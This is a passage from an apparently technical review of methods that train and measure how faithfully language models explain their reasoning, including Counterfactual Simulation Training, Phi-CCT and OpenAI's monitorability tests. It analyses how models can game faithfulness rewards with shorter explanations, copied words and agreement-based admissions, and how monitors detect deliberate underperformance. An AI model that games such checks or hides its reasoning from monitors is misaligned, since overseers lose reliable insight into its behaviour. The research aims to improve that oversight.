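The LIME and LIG rankings didn't match in the first place. Admoni and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings of the same five explanations for each of 10,880 ECQA questions. The methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would give the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call this "moderate agreement". The failure to transfer is therefore not evidence of gaming. The two methods might measure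 unrelated aspects of faithfulness, or at least one of them might be unable to tell which explanation is more faithful. Either way, a gain on one of them is weak evidence that explanations became more faithful overall.

The corruption tests and unlearning seem to have something in common. Between 15% and 25% of the chains of thought that Sun and colleagues selected for one were also selected for the other. If all 40 samples were candidates, random selection would give an overlap of 2.5%. Some transfer between them is therefore expected, but they may share something other than faithfulness.

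Scores that were not trained on may have risen because the models became more confident in their answers. Early Answering, Adding Mistake and Filler Token all subtract the probability of the answer with damaged reasoning from its probability with the original reasoning. Suppose training raises the probability with the original reasoning from 80% to 95%, while the probability with damaged reasoning stays at 60%. All three scores rise from 0.20 to 0.35, although the model's response to damaged reasoning has not changed. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose after every training run, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, so the models may well have become more confident too. This would also explain why the Filler Token score rose by a similar amount whichever measure the models trained on, and slightly more with three of the other measures than with Filler Token itself.

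Another possibility is that the model gets worse at answering without its reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests that scores may be higher on tasks that models can't do unaided, because they rely more on what they write. The untrained models in FaithMATE fit this pattern. Their Early Answering scores were between 0.03 and 0.12 on OpenBookQA, where they got about 80% of questions right, and around 0.7 on LogiQA, where they got between 46% and 62% right. A model that relies more on its written reasoning is more causally faithful, but it could get that way by losing the ability to answer unaided.

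A third possibility is that answers become easier to change. This would raise the scores on the damage-based corruption tests, the unlearning measure and all three of Doi and colleagues' styles, since a changed or less probable answer counts as a success in each of them. It wouldn't obviously raise CC-SHAP, which isn't scored this way. CC-SHAP rose in 42 of 48 cases after training on corruption tests, which is some evidence of a broader improvement. But the average gains were at most 0.033, and for Llama on LogiQA the score started at 0.98, so it had almost no room to rise.

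## Tests with predictions of behaviour on changed inputs

Counterfactual simulatability is a test based on prediction, in which a simulator reads the explanation of one answer and predicts the model's answer to a changed input. If a model's answers have become easier to change, they are also harder to predict, so its score on such a test should fall rather than rise. However, drift in the model's answers can also raise the score if it makes them more predictable.

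*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this idea to language models and split it into two measures. Precision is how often the predictions an explanation supports are correct. Generality is the variety of inputs for which it supports a prediction. Simulatability did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to please human raters may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

### Consistent answers to follow-up questions

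Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train for this property in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. In their example, a model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly. Anyone who read that explanation would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too, but it says they can't.

They made their training data as follows:

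1. GPT-4 reads a question and an explanation, and writes follow-up questions that the explanation should settle, such as whether penguins can fly.
2. Claude 2 answers the follow-up questions, with instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation.
3. A Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters learns to imitate the resulting answers and explanations.

In the paper's illustration, step 2 produces the answer "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". This example teaches the model to keep a false generalisation and replace a correct answer with a wrong one that fits the generalisation.

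The consistency score was the share of follow-up answers that matched what a simulator expected from the explanation. On the four datasets used for training, the average rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven unseen datasets, the relative gain was 4.5%, with the average rising from 76.1% to 79.4% for related questions and from 73.7% to 77.1% for rephrased ones. Chen and colleagues report an improvement on every dataset for both kinds of question, but the score for rephrased questions on BoolQ fell from 73.9% to 72.3%.

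Training and evaluation use the same notion of consistency. GPT-4 wrote the related questions for both, and the training examples contain the kind of answer that scores well. The results on unseen datasets therefore show that the learned consistency carries over to new questions, but not that the explanations are more faithful. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the training improves faithfulness, and they treat consistency and faithfulness as separate properties.

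One of their examples shows how the score can rise without the explanation improving. They asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*. Both before and after training, the model explained that the films came out in 2015 and 2014, except that the trained model gave their full titles. Yet the consistency of this explanation rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because the model's answers to related questions had changed. In another example, the explanation itself became more precise. The average gain doesn't show which kind of change was more common.

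### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts designed a method that can tell these changes apart. Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) works on chains of thought and has five steps:

1. **Make pairs of inputs.** In the cue version, the original input is a multiple-choice question with a cue, and the counterfactual input is the same question without it. In the generic version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking which organisms appear last after a forest fire instead of first. Hase and Potts keep only generic questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer, so that the simulator can't succeed by solving the question itself.
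2. **Collect answers.** The model answers both inputs, reasoning before each answer.
3. **Score the reasoning.** A simulator reads the original question, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the answer to the counterfactual input. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. **Rewrite failures.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites reasoning that failed, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. This nearly always works for cues, but at best 70% to 80% of the time for generic questions. For those, the model also writes 16 chains of thought per question, which gives more chances of a success.
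5. **Train.** The model learns to write the successful reasoning and to avoid the failures. The process then repeats from step 2, for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, the loss for each example is:

loss = −R × log(probability of the good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − probability of the bad reasoning and answer)

The first term falls as the good text becomes more probable, and the second falls as the bad text becomes less probable. R is a weight that makes some examples count for more than others.

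### The outcome-only simulator

To set R, Hase and Potts use an outcome-only simulator, which sees the model's original answer but not its reasoning. If only the simulator with the reasoning predicts correctly, the reasoning helped. If only the outcome-only simulator predicts correctly, the reasoning was misleading. R is 5 in both cases.

The same comparison shows where a gain came from. If both simulators improve equally, the model's answers have become more predictable, whereas if only the simulator given the reasoning improves, the reasoning has become more informative. In the *Age of Ultron* example, an outcome-only simulator might have shown that the improvement came from the answers.

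Hase and Potts trained OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on four datasets covering logical inference, everyday ethics, justice and law. For cues, the score of the simulator given the reasoning rose by 31 to 48 points, while the score of the simulator given only the outcome stayed about the same, so the gain came from the reasoning.

Training can still change how often the model follows cues. The outcome-only simulator rarely predicts that a cue changed an answer, so reasoning helps prediction mostly in examples where the cue did change it. Giving these examples a large weight encourages the model to admit following the cue, but also to follow it. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept cue-following roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase it. They also train on the model's own answers to the counterfactual inputs to keep those answers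 stable. The lack of drift therefore depends partly on careful tuning, and anyone using the method with other settings would need to check for drift again.

### G-mean

The scores for cues use G-mean, which combines recall and the false-alarm rate. Recall is how often the simulator detects a change when the cue changed the answer. The false-alarm rate is how often it predicts a change when the answer stayed the same.

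G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Plain accuracy would be misleading because cues usually don't change the answer. If a cue changes 16% of answers, a simulator that always predicts no change is right 84% of the time, but its recall and G-mean are both 0.

On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while the false-alarm rate stayed under 3%. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, G-mean would be √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 before training and √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92 after. This 58-point gain is larger than the 31 to 48 points reported for the four datasets, so the recall figures may come from a different run.

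G-mean can rise even if a model hasn't learned to tell when a cue affects its answers. If a model reports following the cue in a random half of its answers, its recall and false-alarm rate are both 50%, which gives a G-mean of 50%. Untrained models rarely report following the cue and often score well below 50%. They could reach 50% just by reporting it more often, so only the part of a score above 50% requires the model to distinguish answers where it followed the cue from those where it didn't.

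### Unseen cues and datasets

Hase and Potts trained models on six cues, such as a tick beside an option, a leaked answer key or a professor's opinion. They then tested the models on six others, including a claim about the model's previous answer, a memory from school and the verdict of a ouija board. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, GPT-OSS reached a G-mean of 81% on the unseen cues when training included rewriting, and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words; with rewriting, the average was 133. If anything, this comparison favoured reinforcement learning, because Hase and Potts used the kind of simulator that suited it best.

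The table gives G-mean in percent for other held-out tests. The three rows for the smaller GPT-OSS show results for a model trained only on MMLU questions with cues.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen cues, MMLU | Qwen3, 4B | 35 | 61 |
| Unseen cues, MMLU | Qwen3, 235B | 35 | 70 |
| Science questions (ARC) | GPT-OSS, 20B | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| Everyday ethics (ETHICS) | GPT-OSS, 20B | 35.8 | 63.6 |
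| Medical exams (MedQA) | GPT-OSS, 20B | 24.7 | 71.8 |

The gains on unseen datasets range from 28 to 47 points. The largest gain was on MedQA, but the model could have gained 25 of those 47 points by confessing at random. To gain the other 22 points, and nearly all of the improvement on ARC, it had to distinguish cues that mattered from those that didn't.

Models seem to have some of this ability before training. When Hase and Potts described the simulation test in the prompt, the G-mean of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by about 11 points without training. CST raised it by about 36 points. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from getting the model to report what it already could.

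### Where the gains stop

The method hardly worked for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that labels an option incorrect. Hase and Potts trained the large Qwen model on four such cues and tested it on the same four with new questions. G-mean rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. The cues against an answer were nearly as influential, changing 18% of answers compared with 22%. The model fitted its training examples perfectly, so it memorised which admission went with each training question without learning when to make one. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is language models' known difficulty with negation. A general ability to notice influences should not depend so much on their direction.

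On generic questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, though not always because of the reasoning. The reasoning simulator's lead over the outcome-only simulator grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on the justice questions. Simulation improved on everyday ethics and law because the model's answers became more predictable, and it did not improve on MMLU.

Another experiment may explain the difference between cues and generic questions. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original input to the counterfactual one, so the model had to explain its answer to a plain question in a way that showed how a cue would change that answer. The trained model began to mention cues in advance, but the prompt didn't indicate which of the six would appear. If the model discussed a comment marking an answer and the changed question contained a professor's opinion, the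 explanation gave the simulator no useful information. CST seems to work best when the factor under test is conspicuous in the prompt. With a generic change, almost any fact in the question might matter.

Hase and Potts trained separate models for cues and for generic questions, and saw no transfer between the two. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite the gap between their 35-point and 2-point gains as evidence that results with cues may overstate how well a method works in general.

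### Does an admission report a cause or follow a template?

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was really a big deal that a woman ate her husband's donut, and suggests that it wasn't. After training, GPT-OSS writes that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes". It then writes that it will adjust its response "because you have expressed the opinion" that it wasn't a big deal, and answers "no". Without the user's opinion, the model does answer "yes".

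The admission follows a template from the rewriting instructions: reasoning that strongly supports the answer the model gives without the cue, a statement that the cue has changed the answer, and then the changed answer. The trained Qwen model follows this pattern when it defers to a Stanford professor about an arson case. If the cue had no effect, the template is a statement that the model isn't influenced. The low false-alarm rate is the main evidence that the model uses the admission selectively.

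A false-alarm rate under 3% overstates the model's performance, because many of the cases are easy. When the model's answer disagrees with the cue, it clearly didn't follow the cue. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 300 switched to the option the cue favoured, 250 matched the cue but would have done so without it, and 450 went against it. If the model wrongly reports following the cue in 20 of the 250 and none of the 450, its overall false-alarm rate is 20/700, or 2.9%, but its rate in the difficult cases is 8%. That would still be far below a recall of 87%, so the model would not be reporting the cue's influence indiscriminately.

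The trained model might be selective without identifying what caused its original answer. It can solve the question in its reasoning, compare its solution with the cue and, if the two differ, write that it will follow the cue. Because this statement comes before the answer, it may well cause the answer. The explanation would then be faithful to the trained model, but training would have replaced a hidden influence with open deference instead of teaching the model to report the hidden influence. The outcome-only simulator can't detect this change because the final answers stay the same.

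Karvonen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which every answer agreed with the cue. The cue had made that answer much more likely in half of the cases and had made little or no difference in the other half. The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain their answers, before and after training the models on explanations of their own behaviour in ordinary conversations. The training didn't target cues. The table gives the percentage of explanations that attributed the answer to the cue.

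| Model | User's opinion: cue mattered | User's opinion: cue didn't matter | MMLU cues: cue mattered | MMLU cues: cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 8B, trained | 84 | 82 | 59 | 58 |
| 397B, untrained | 0 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| 397B, trained | 61 | 31 | 70 | 29 |

The small model's recall rose from 1% to 84% with user opinions. But its explanations named the cue as the cause almost as often when the cue hadn't mattered, so they contained almost no information about the real cause. Its G-mean would still rise, from about 10 to 39 for user opinions and from 30 to 50 for the MMLU cues. The larger model learned to distinguish somewhat between cases where the cue mattered and cases where it didn't, but it also produced many more false alarms.

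The small model could learn the distinction. Karvonen and colleagues trained another copy to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change to the prompt would change its behaviour. When asked about removing the user's opinion, this copy said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. However, this skill may not depend on inside knowledge, because a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen's behaviour predicted Qwen's behaviour on new cases as well as Qwen itself did.

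### How much depends on the simulator

Hase and Potts's appendix compares three simulators: a large Qwen model, DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning of its own. With rewriting, all three work well for training. But each run appears to use the same simulator to select the training data and to score the result, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning that helps one simulator predict behaviour also helps another. This matters mainly for generic questions, where a gain of 2 points might depend on how a particular simulator interprets certain phrases. It matters little for cues, because any reader can understand an admission such as "I will defer to his judgment".

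Karvonen and colleagues found that the choice of simulator can reverse a result. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and had another model investigate each one by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function with parameters named "max" and "min". It made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues trained the Qwen models to produce explanations like those from the investigations, then gave the trained models' explanations of new behaviours to five simulators.

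The trained models' explanations improved the predictions of the weakest simulators and worsened those of the strongest. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so relying on the claims could harm their predictions more. Someone who used only a weak simulator would have concluded that training made the explanations more informative.

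A simulator might also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers on examples chosen so that the classifier was wrong half the time. Always giving the correct label would score 50%. Simulators given only the task and the class names, and no information about the classifier, scored above 70% on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of its errors. Showing them explanations of other examples changed their predictions only slightly.

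Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" forces simulators to use the explanations, but it also rewards label leakage. The highest-scoring explanations simply named the predicted class, which revealed what each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's errors, adding a deliberately leaky explanation as a baseline, and using several simulators.

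### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues designed a measure for comparing models whose answers are not equally predictable. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) divides the improvement that explanations bring by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If simulators predict 70% of a model's answers without its explanations and 79% with them, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score means they make predictions worse. The simulator without explanations is the baseline, like Hase and Potts's outcome-only simulator. Comparing predictions with and without explanations is becoming common, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does so with people as well as language models.

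The choice of changed inputs strongly affects what the test measures. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the new question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the simulator also needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues avoid such questions by using real records, such as descriptions of patients or employees, from seven datasets. The original and changed inputs differ in at most two features.

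Across 7,000 pairs and five simulators, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which corresponds to the NSG of 11% to 37% mentioned earlier. The average NSG was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall from 100% arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured NSG was 35.6%, and even a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach only 77.8%.

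Averages also hide serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five simulators. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

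Mayne and colleagues suggest NSG as a possible training target. Anyone who trains on it should also report prediction accuracy with and without explanations, because NSG can rise even as the explanations add less to accuracy. Suppose training makes the model's answers more predictable, so that accuracy rises from 70% to 90% without explanations and from 79% to 94% with them. The explanations then add 4 points instead of 9, but NSG rises from 30% to 40%.

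A good score on one kind of task may also not extend to others. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from untrained models' explanations of unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations. They suggest their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because explaining a classification based on a few listed features is a different task from explaining an odd mistake in a long response.

### Why cue tests are losing their signal

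Mayne and colleagues developed NSG partly because they think cue tests no longer work on the newest models. A cue test can reveal an unfaithful explanation only if the cue changes the answer. In a summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring the usual cues and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in its report on that model that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

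Newer Claude models still follow some cues, especially those that point to the correct answer, but they follow misleading cues less often than older models did. In Hase and Potts's study, the training cues changed 35% of GPT-OSS's answers on MMLU, and the unseen cues changed 16%.

As cues become less influential, answers that change by chance make up a larger share of the cases that a test counts. This may have happened in Imran and colleagues' study. When GPT-OSS answers the same plain question twice, its answers disagree 4% of the time. That matters little when a cue changes 35% of answers, but it would matter a lot if a cue changed only 5% or 6%.

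Another way around this problem is to investigate behaviour that nobody planted. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a Qwen model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always chose it and cited its popularity in its reasoning. When the show was at the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Position had mattered much more than popularity, although the prompt contained none of the usual hints.

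### How laboratories measure this now

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed three types of test for it. Intervention tests change the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect the effect, much as cue tests do. Process tests check whether the monitor can tell how the model solved a problem, and outcome-property tests check whether it can predict features of the output, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

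Guan, Wang and colleagues released much of the test suite in April 2026 (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). OpenAI has added results from the suite to its published reports on models from o3 to GPT-5.4 and says it will do the same for future reasoning models. The suite's metric, g-mean², is a version of the squared G-mean.

OpenAI has also had to deal with fading signals. For each problem in an intervention test, the model gives 30 responses with the change and 30 without it. Guan and colleagues originally kept every problem on which the change seemed to have an effect in the expected direction, which let through about half of the problems with no effect. They now use 60% of the responses to check that the effect is clear and calculate the score from the other 40%, so a chance result that gets a problem into the test can't also inflate its score. If fewer than 10% of the problems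 show an effect, they don't report a result.

The new filter changed their reading of one training run, in a test where the prompt gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose. After about step 600, too few problems showed any effect to give a reliable score. The model had mostly stopped answering badly on purpose, so there was little for the monitor to detect. Before the new filter, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training, as if the model had begun to hide its reasoning.

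Guan and colleagues say they track monitorability because faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. For example, a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication has left out part of its computation, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the rest. They also say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, so that the reasoning stays informative. Counterfactual Simulation Training applies this kind of pressure, although its purpose is to make the reasoning more informative.

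In its reports, Anthropic uses tools that interpret a model's internal activations to address questions that no experiment on the prompt can settle, such as whether the model privately suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on behaviours whose causes they could check. None of the tools helped a strong model predict better than it could from the conversation alone which changes to the prompt would change the behaviour.

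## Tests of whether explanations follow the model's current behaviour

Researchers who train a model to report what influenced its answers usually label those influences before training. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question that comes with the hint "A", but answers B without the hint. The label records that the hint changed the answer. Training can also change the model's answers, so afterwards it may answer B with or without the hint. If it still reports that the hint changed its answer, the report matches the label but is now false.

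Karvonen and colleagues point out that as a model's behaviour drifts, training it on old labels increasingly means training it to explain a different model. The model might score well against those labels only because it has learned how it used to behave. Counterfactual Simulation Training reduces the problem by collecting new answers in every round, but many methods label their data only once.

### Scoring mentions against influence

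Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to mention whatever had influenced their answers. They altered each question by inserting a random word, such as "secretly", or by adding someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The opinions always favoured a wrong answer. For each altered question they recorded two values:

- Influence is 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer, and 0 otherwise.
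- Mention is 1 if the explanation of the new answer contains the insertion, and 0 otherwise.

Phi-CCT is the correlation, across a dataset, between whether part of the input influences the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. Siegel and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a simpler version of an earlier score that required the probability of every possible answer. Phi-CCT requires only the model's text, and it accounts for 92% of the variance in the earlier score.

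Here is an invented example with 2,000 altered questions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not influential | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

φ = (800 × 850 − 200 × 150) ÷ √(1,000 × 1,000 × 950 × 1,050) ≈ 0.65

A model that mentions every insertion gets nothing for it. Its "not mentioned" column is empty, so the top of the formula is 1,000 × 0 − 0 × 1,000 = 0. (The bottom is also 0, which strictly makes the correlation undefined, but Cheah and colleagues treat it as zero.)

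A correlation can't be calculated from a single explanation, so training uses the 1-or-0 reward for agreement described earlier. In the example, the average reward is 1,650 ÷ 2,000, or 0.825. With ordinary data, a model could earn a high reward by never mentioning the insertion. If only 1.4% of insertions were influential, as on one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, it would average 0.986. Cheah and colleagues therefore made half of their examples influential, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion averages only 0.5.

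They balanced the test data in the same way, which makes the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. If the model in the example kept the same mention rates but only 1.4% of insertions were influential, φ would fall to about 0.21, and about 93% of the insertions it mentioned would not have changed its answer.

### Large gains on opinions, small ones elsewhere

The training questions came from two datasets, one about whether one sentence follows from another and one about social situations. The unseen datasets were ComVE, which contains sensible and nonsensical sentences, and StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The table shows Phi-CCT before and after reinforcement learning, for models trained and tested on the same kind of insertion.

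| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets, new questions | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random words | Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| User opinions | Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| User opinions | Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

All four gains on familiar datasets are clear. Cheah and colleagues also describe the generalisation to unseen datasets as consistent, but the table doesn't support that for random words. The uncertainty there is about ±0.07, so Qwen shows no detectable gain and Llama's gain is borderline. The score of 0.691 is for one model and one kind of insertion, and Cheah and colleagues don't explain why it is higher than the same model's score on familiar datasets.

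Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. The largest gain on familiar datasets was for Llama trained on user opinions and tested on random words, where Phi-CCT rose from 0.048 to 0.178. Qwen scored 0.208 on the same test, compared with 0.210 before training. The paper's text reverses the direction shown in its table, describing the 0.178 as transfer from random words to opinions, and takes this as a sign that the model learned an abstract rule. It argues that random words are a harder training signal because the model can't rely on a fixed phrase. If the table is right, transfer was weaker in the direction this argument favours, since Llama trained on random words scored only 0.057 on opinions.

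Cheah and colleagues also used SFT to train copies of the models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. In several places, the paper's text gives the same scores for this training as for reinforcement learning, but the tables give different scores. For Qwen, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. On unseen datasets it reached only 0.115 and 0.132. The Llama figures are hard to interpret because each trained copy scored far better on the kind of insertion it hadn't trained on, which suggests that the rows are swapped.

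When asked for an explanation instead of a yes or no, the models trained this way often wrote that the word had no effect. So a model can learn to detect an influence when asked about it directly without learning to mention it in its explanations.

### Shorter explanations and exact words

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model might shorten its explanations to avoid accidentally mentioning an insertion, or it might copy large parts of the prompt to make sure the insertion appeared.

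Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues call this a "risk-averse" strategy and acknowledge that it may leave out context a human overseer needs. Shortening explanations can't produce a high Phi-CCT on its own, but it can raise a correlation score somewhat, as the earlier example showed.

Copying was measured as the number of distinct words that an explanation shared with the prompt, divided by the explanation's length. This ratio didn't rise significantly for explanations that correctly mentioned an influential insertion, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, a model needs to copy only one word to earn the reward, which would barely change the ratio.

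The program that detects mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so it can miss an explanation that makes the same point in other words. In one example, Qwen had to judge whether a text implied that "a model is smilingly doing a shoot". Untrained Qwen wrote that the text says nothing about smiling, and the program recorded no mention. A trained version made the same point using the word "smilingly", and the program recorded a mention. Only the second explanation earns the reward, so some of the measured gain may come from a habit of repeating exact words. This problem is separate from the earlier warning about explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs.

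The program also counts mentions that don't help explain the answer. When Llama was asked whether "Rumi's early work" appeared in a magazine, it began its explanation by restating the question, including the inserted word "early". That word hadn't affected its answer, so the program counted the restatement as a false alarm.

The program checks only for words, which matters more with opinions. In one example, Qwen answered B on its own but C when the user's colleague favoured C. The trained model gave an ordinary argument for C and then added "The colleague's answer of C is correct". The program counts this as disclosing the influence, although the sentence states only that the colleague is right, not that the colleague changed the model's answer. Another explanation ends with almost the same sentence about a friend.

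A model could get most of the reward by mentioning the suggestion whenever its answer agrees with it. Suppose all 1,000 influenced answers agree with the suggestion, along with 300 of the 1,000 uninfluenced answers. A model that mentions the suggestion in only those 1,300 cases gets a Phi-CCT of 0.73, higher than any score in the results table. It only has to compare two letters, and needs no information about what it would have answered without the suggestion.

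One printed example counts against this explanation. Qwen chose B both with and without a suggestion of B from the user's family, and the trained model correctly left the family out of its explanation. The published scores don't show how typical this example is. The harder test by Karvonen and colleagues, which used only answers that agreed with the cue, would distinguish between the two possibilities.

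### Whose answers did the test use?

Cheah and colleagues calculated the influence labels once, from the original models, and didn't update them during training. The reward applied only to the explanations, but the same weights produce the answers, so training could change the answers too. They acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect answers that shifted towards the old labels. For example, a model that learns to mention the teacher on certain questions might also start deferring to the teacher on them. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure how far the answers shifted or whether accuracy changed.

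The paper is also inconsistent about which model's decisions the evaluation used. One passage says it used the trained model's current decisions, while the limitations section says it used the original model's. The printed examples fit the limitations section's account. In more than ten of them, the original model and both trained versions have identical answers. In one, a trained Llama model starts by explaining answer B and then argues that "the most logical answer is actually A", as if B had been supplied to it.

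If the test used the original answers, drift can't have raised the scores, but they measure how well the trained model explains the behaviour of the model before training. If it used current answers, the scores measure how well the trained model explains its own behaviour, but drift may have inflated them. Cheah and colleagues propose recalculating influence at every training step in future work. It would take less compute to rerun the trained model with and without each insertion, find the questions where its behaviour changed during training, and check whether its explanations match the old behaviour or the new.

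### Where old and new behaviour differ

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this check in *Looking Inward*. They trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own responses, such as what the second character would be. They then changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training on questions about itself. On prompts where its response had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The results were similar for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-3.5. The predictions were very simple, and the models couldn't reliably predict properties of longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character.

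Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, applied the same idea to explanations. They asked a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters what would happen if someone removed a particular cue from the prompt. The model had to reply in a fixed form, saying whether its response would change and what the response would be without the cue. They trained separate models for three tasks:

- Hints: the model answers exam-style questions, and the cue is a suggested answer.
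- Moral judgements: the model decides whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly, and the cue is a system prompt that frames the story.
- Refusals: the model decides whether to comply with a request, and the cue is a system prompt that gives the user a role, such as teacher.

The labels came from the original model. To limit drift, Guo and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

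loss = −log(probability of the labelled explanation) + λ × KL(original model's answers, current model's answers)

The KL term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, and λ sets how strongly training penalises changed answers. The main experiments used λ = 1, which reduced drift but did not eliminate it. The remaining drift makes the test possible.

On new questions about hints, the trained model's explanations matched its original behaviour 78.5% of the time and its current behaviour about 88% of the time. An explanation counted as a match only if it correctly stated both whether the answer would change and what it would change to. The untrained model, given a few examples in its prompt, scored between 14% and 18% across the three tasks.

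The difference comes entirely from questions where the model's behaviour changed. On these, the explanations matched the new behaviour rather than the old in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although every label had described the old behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They found the same pattern for hints in four other models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the smaller GPT-OSS model.

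Removing the penalty reversed the result. The model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one. During training on hints, the model's answers with and without the hint both agreed with the original's about 54% of the time, compared with 86% with the penalty. The worry about stale labels is therefore justified, since a model can learn to explain its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour.

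The trained model's behaviour might simply have become easier to describe, which would also explain the main result. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy matched that behaviour 78.5% of the time, as often as the trained model had matched the original's. The new behaviour was therefore no easier to learn, and the trained model described it better than the copy did.

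The refusal result is weaker than the other two, perhaps partly because the training data had little variety. The original model's decisions to refuse were very stable, so a role almost never turned compliance into refusal, and the trained model never learned to predict that change.

### Copying activations between prompts

Guo and colleagues also looked for coupling inside the hint model with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They paired two questions that contained the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. They then copied the values from one question (the source) into the other (the target), one layer and word position at a time. For each copy they measured the effect on the answer and, separately, on the explanation:

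effect = (score after copying − target's score) ÷ (source's score − target's score)

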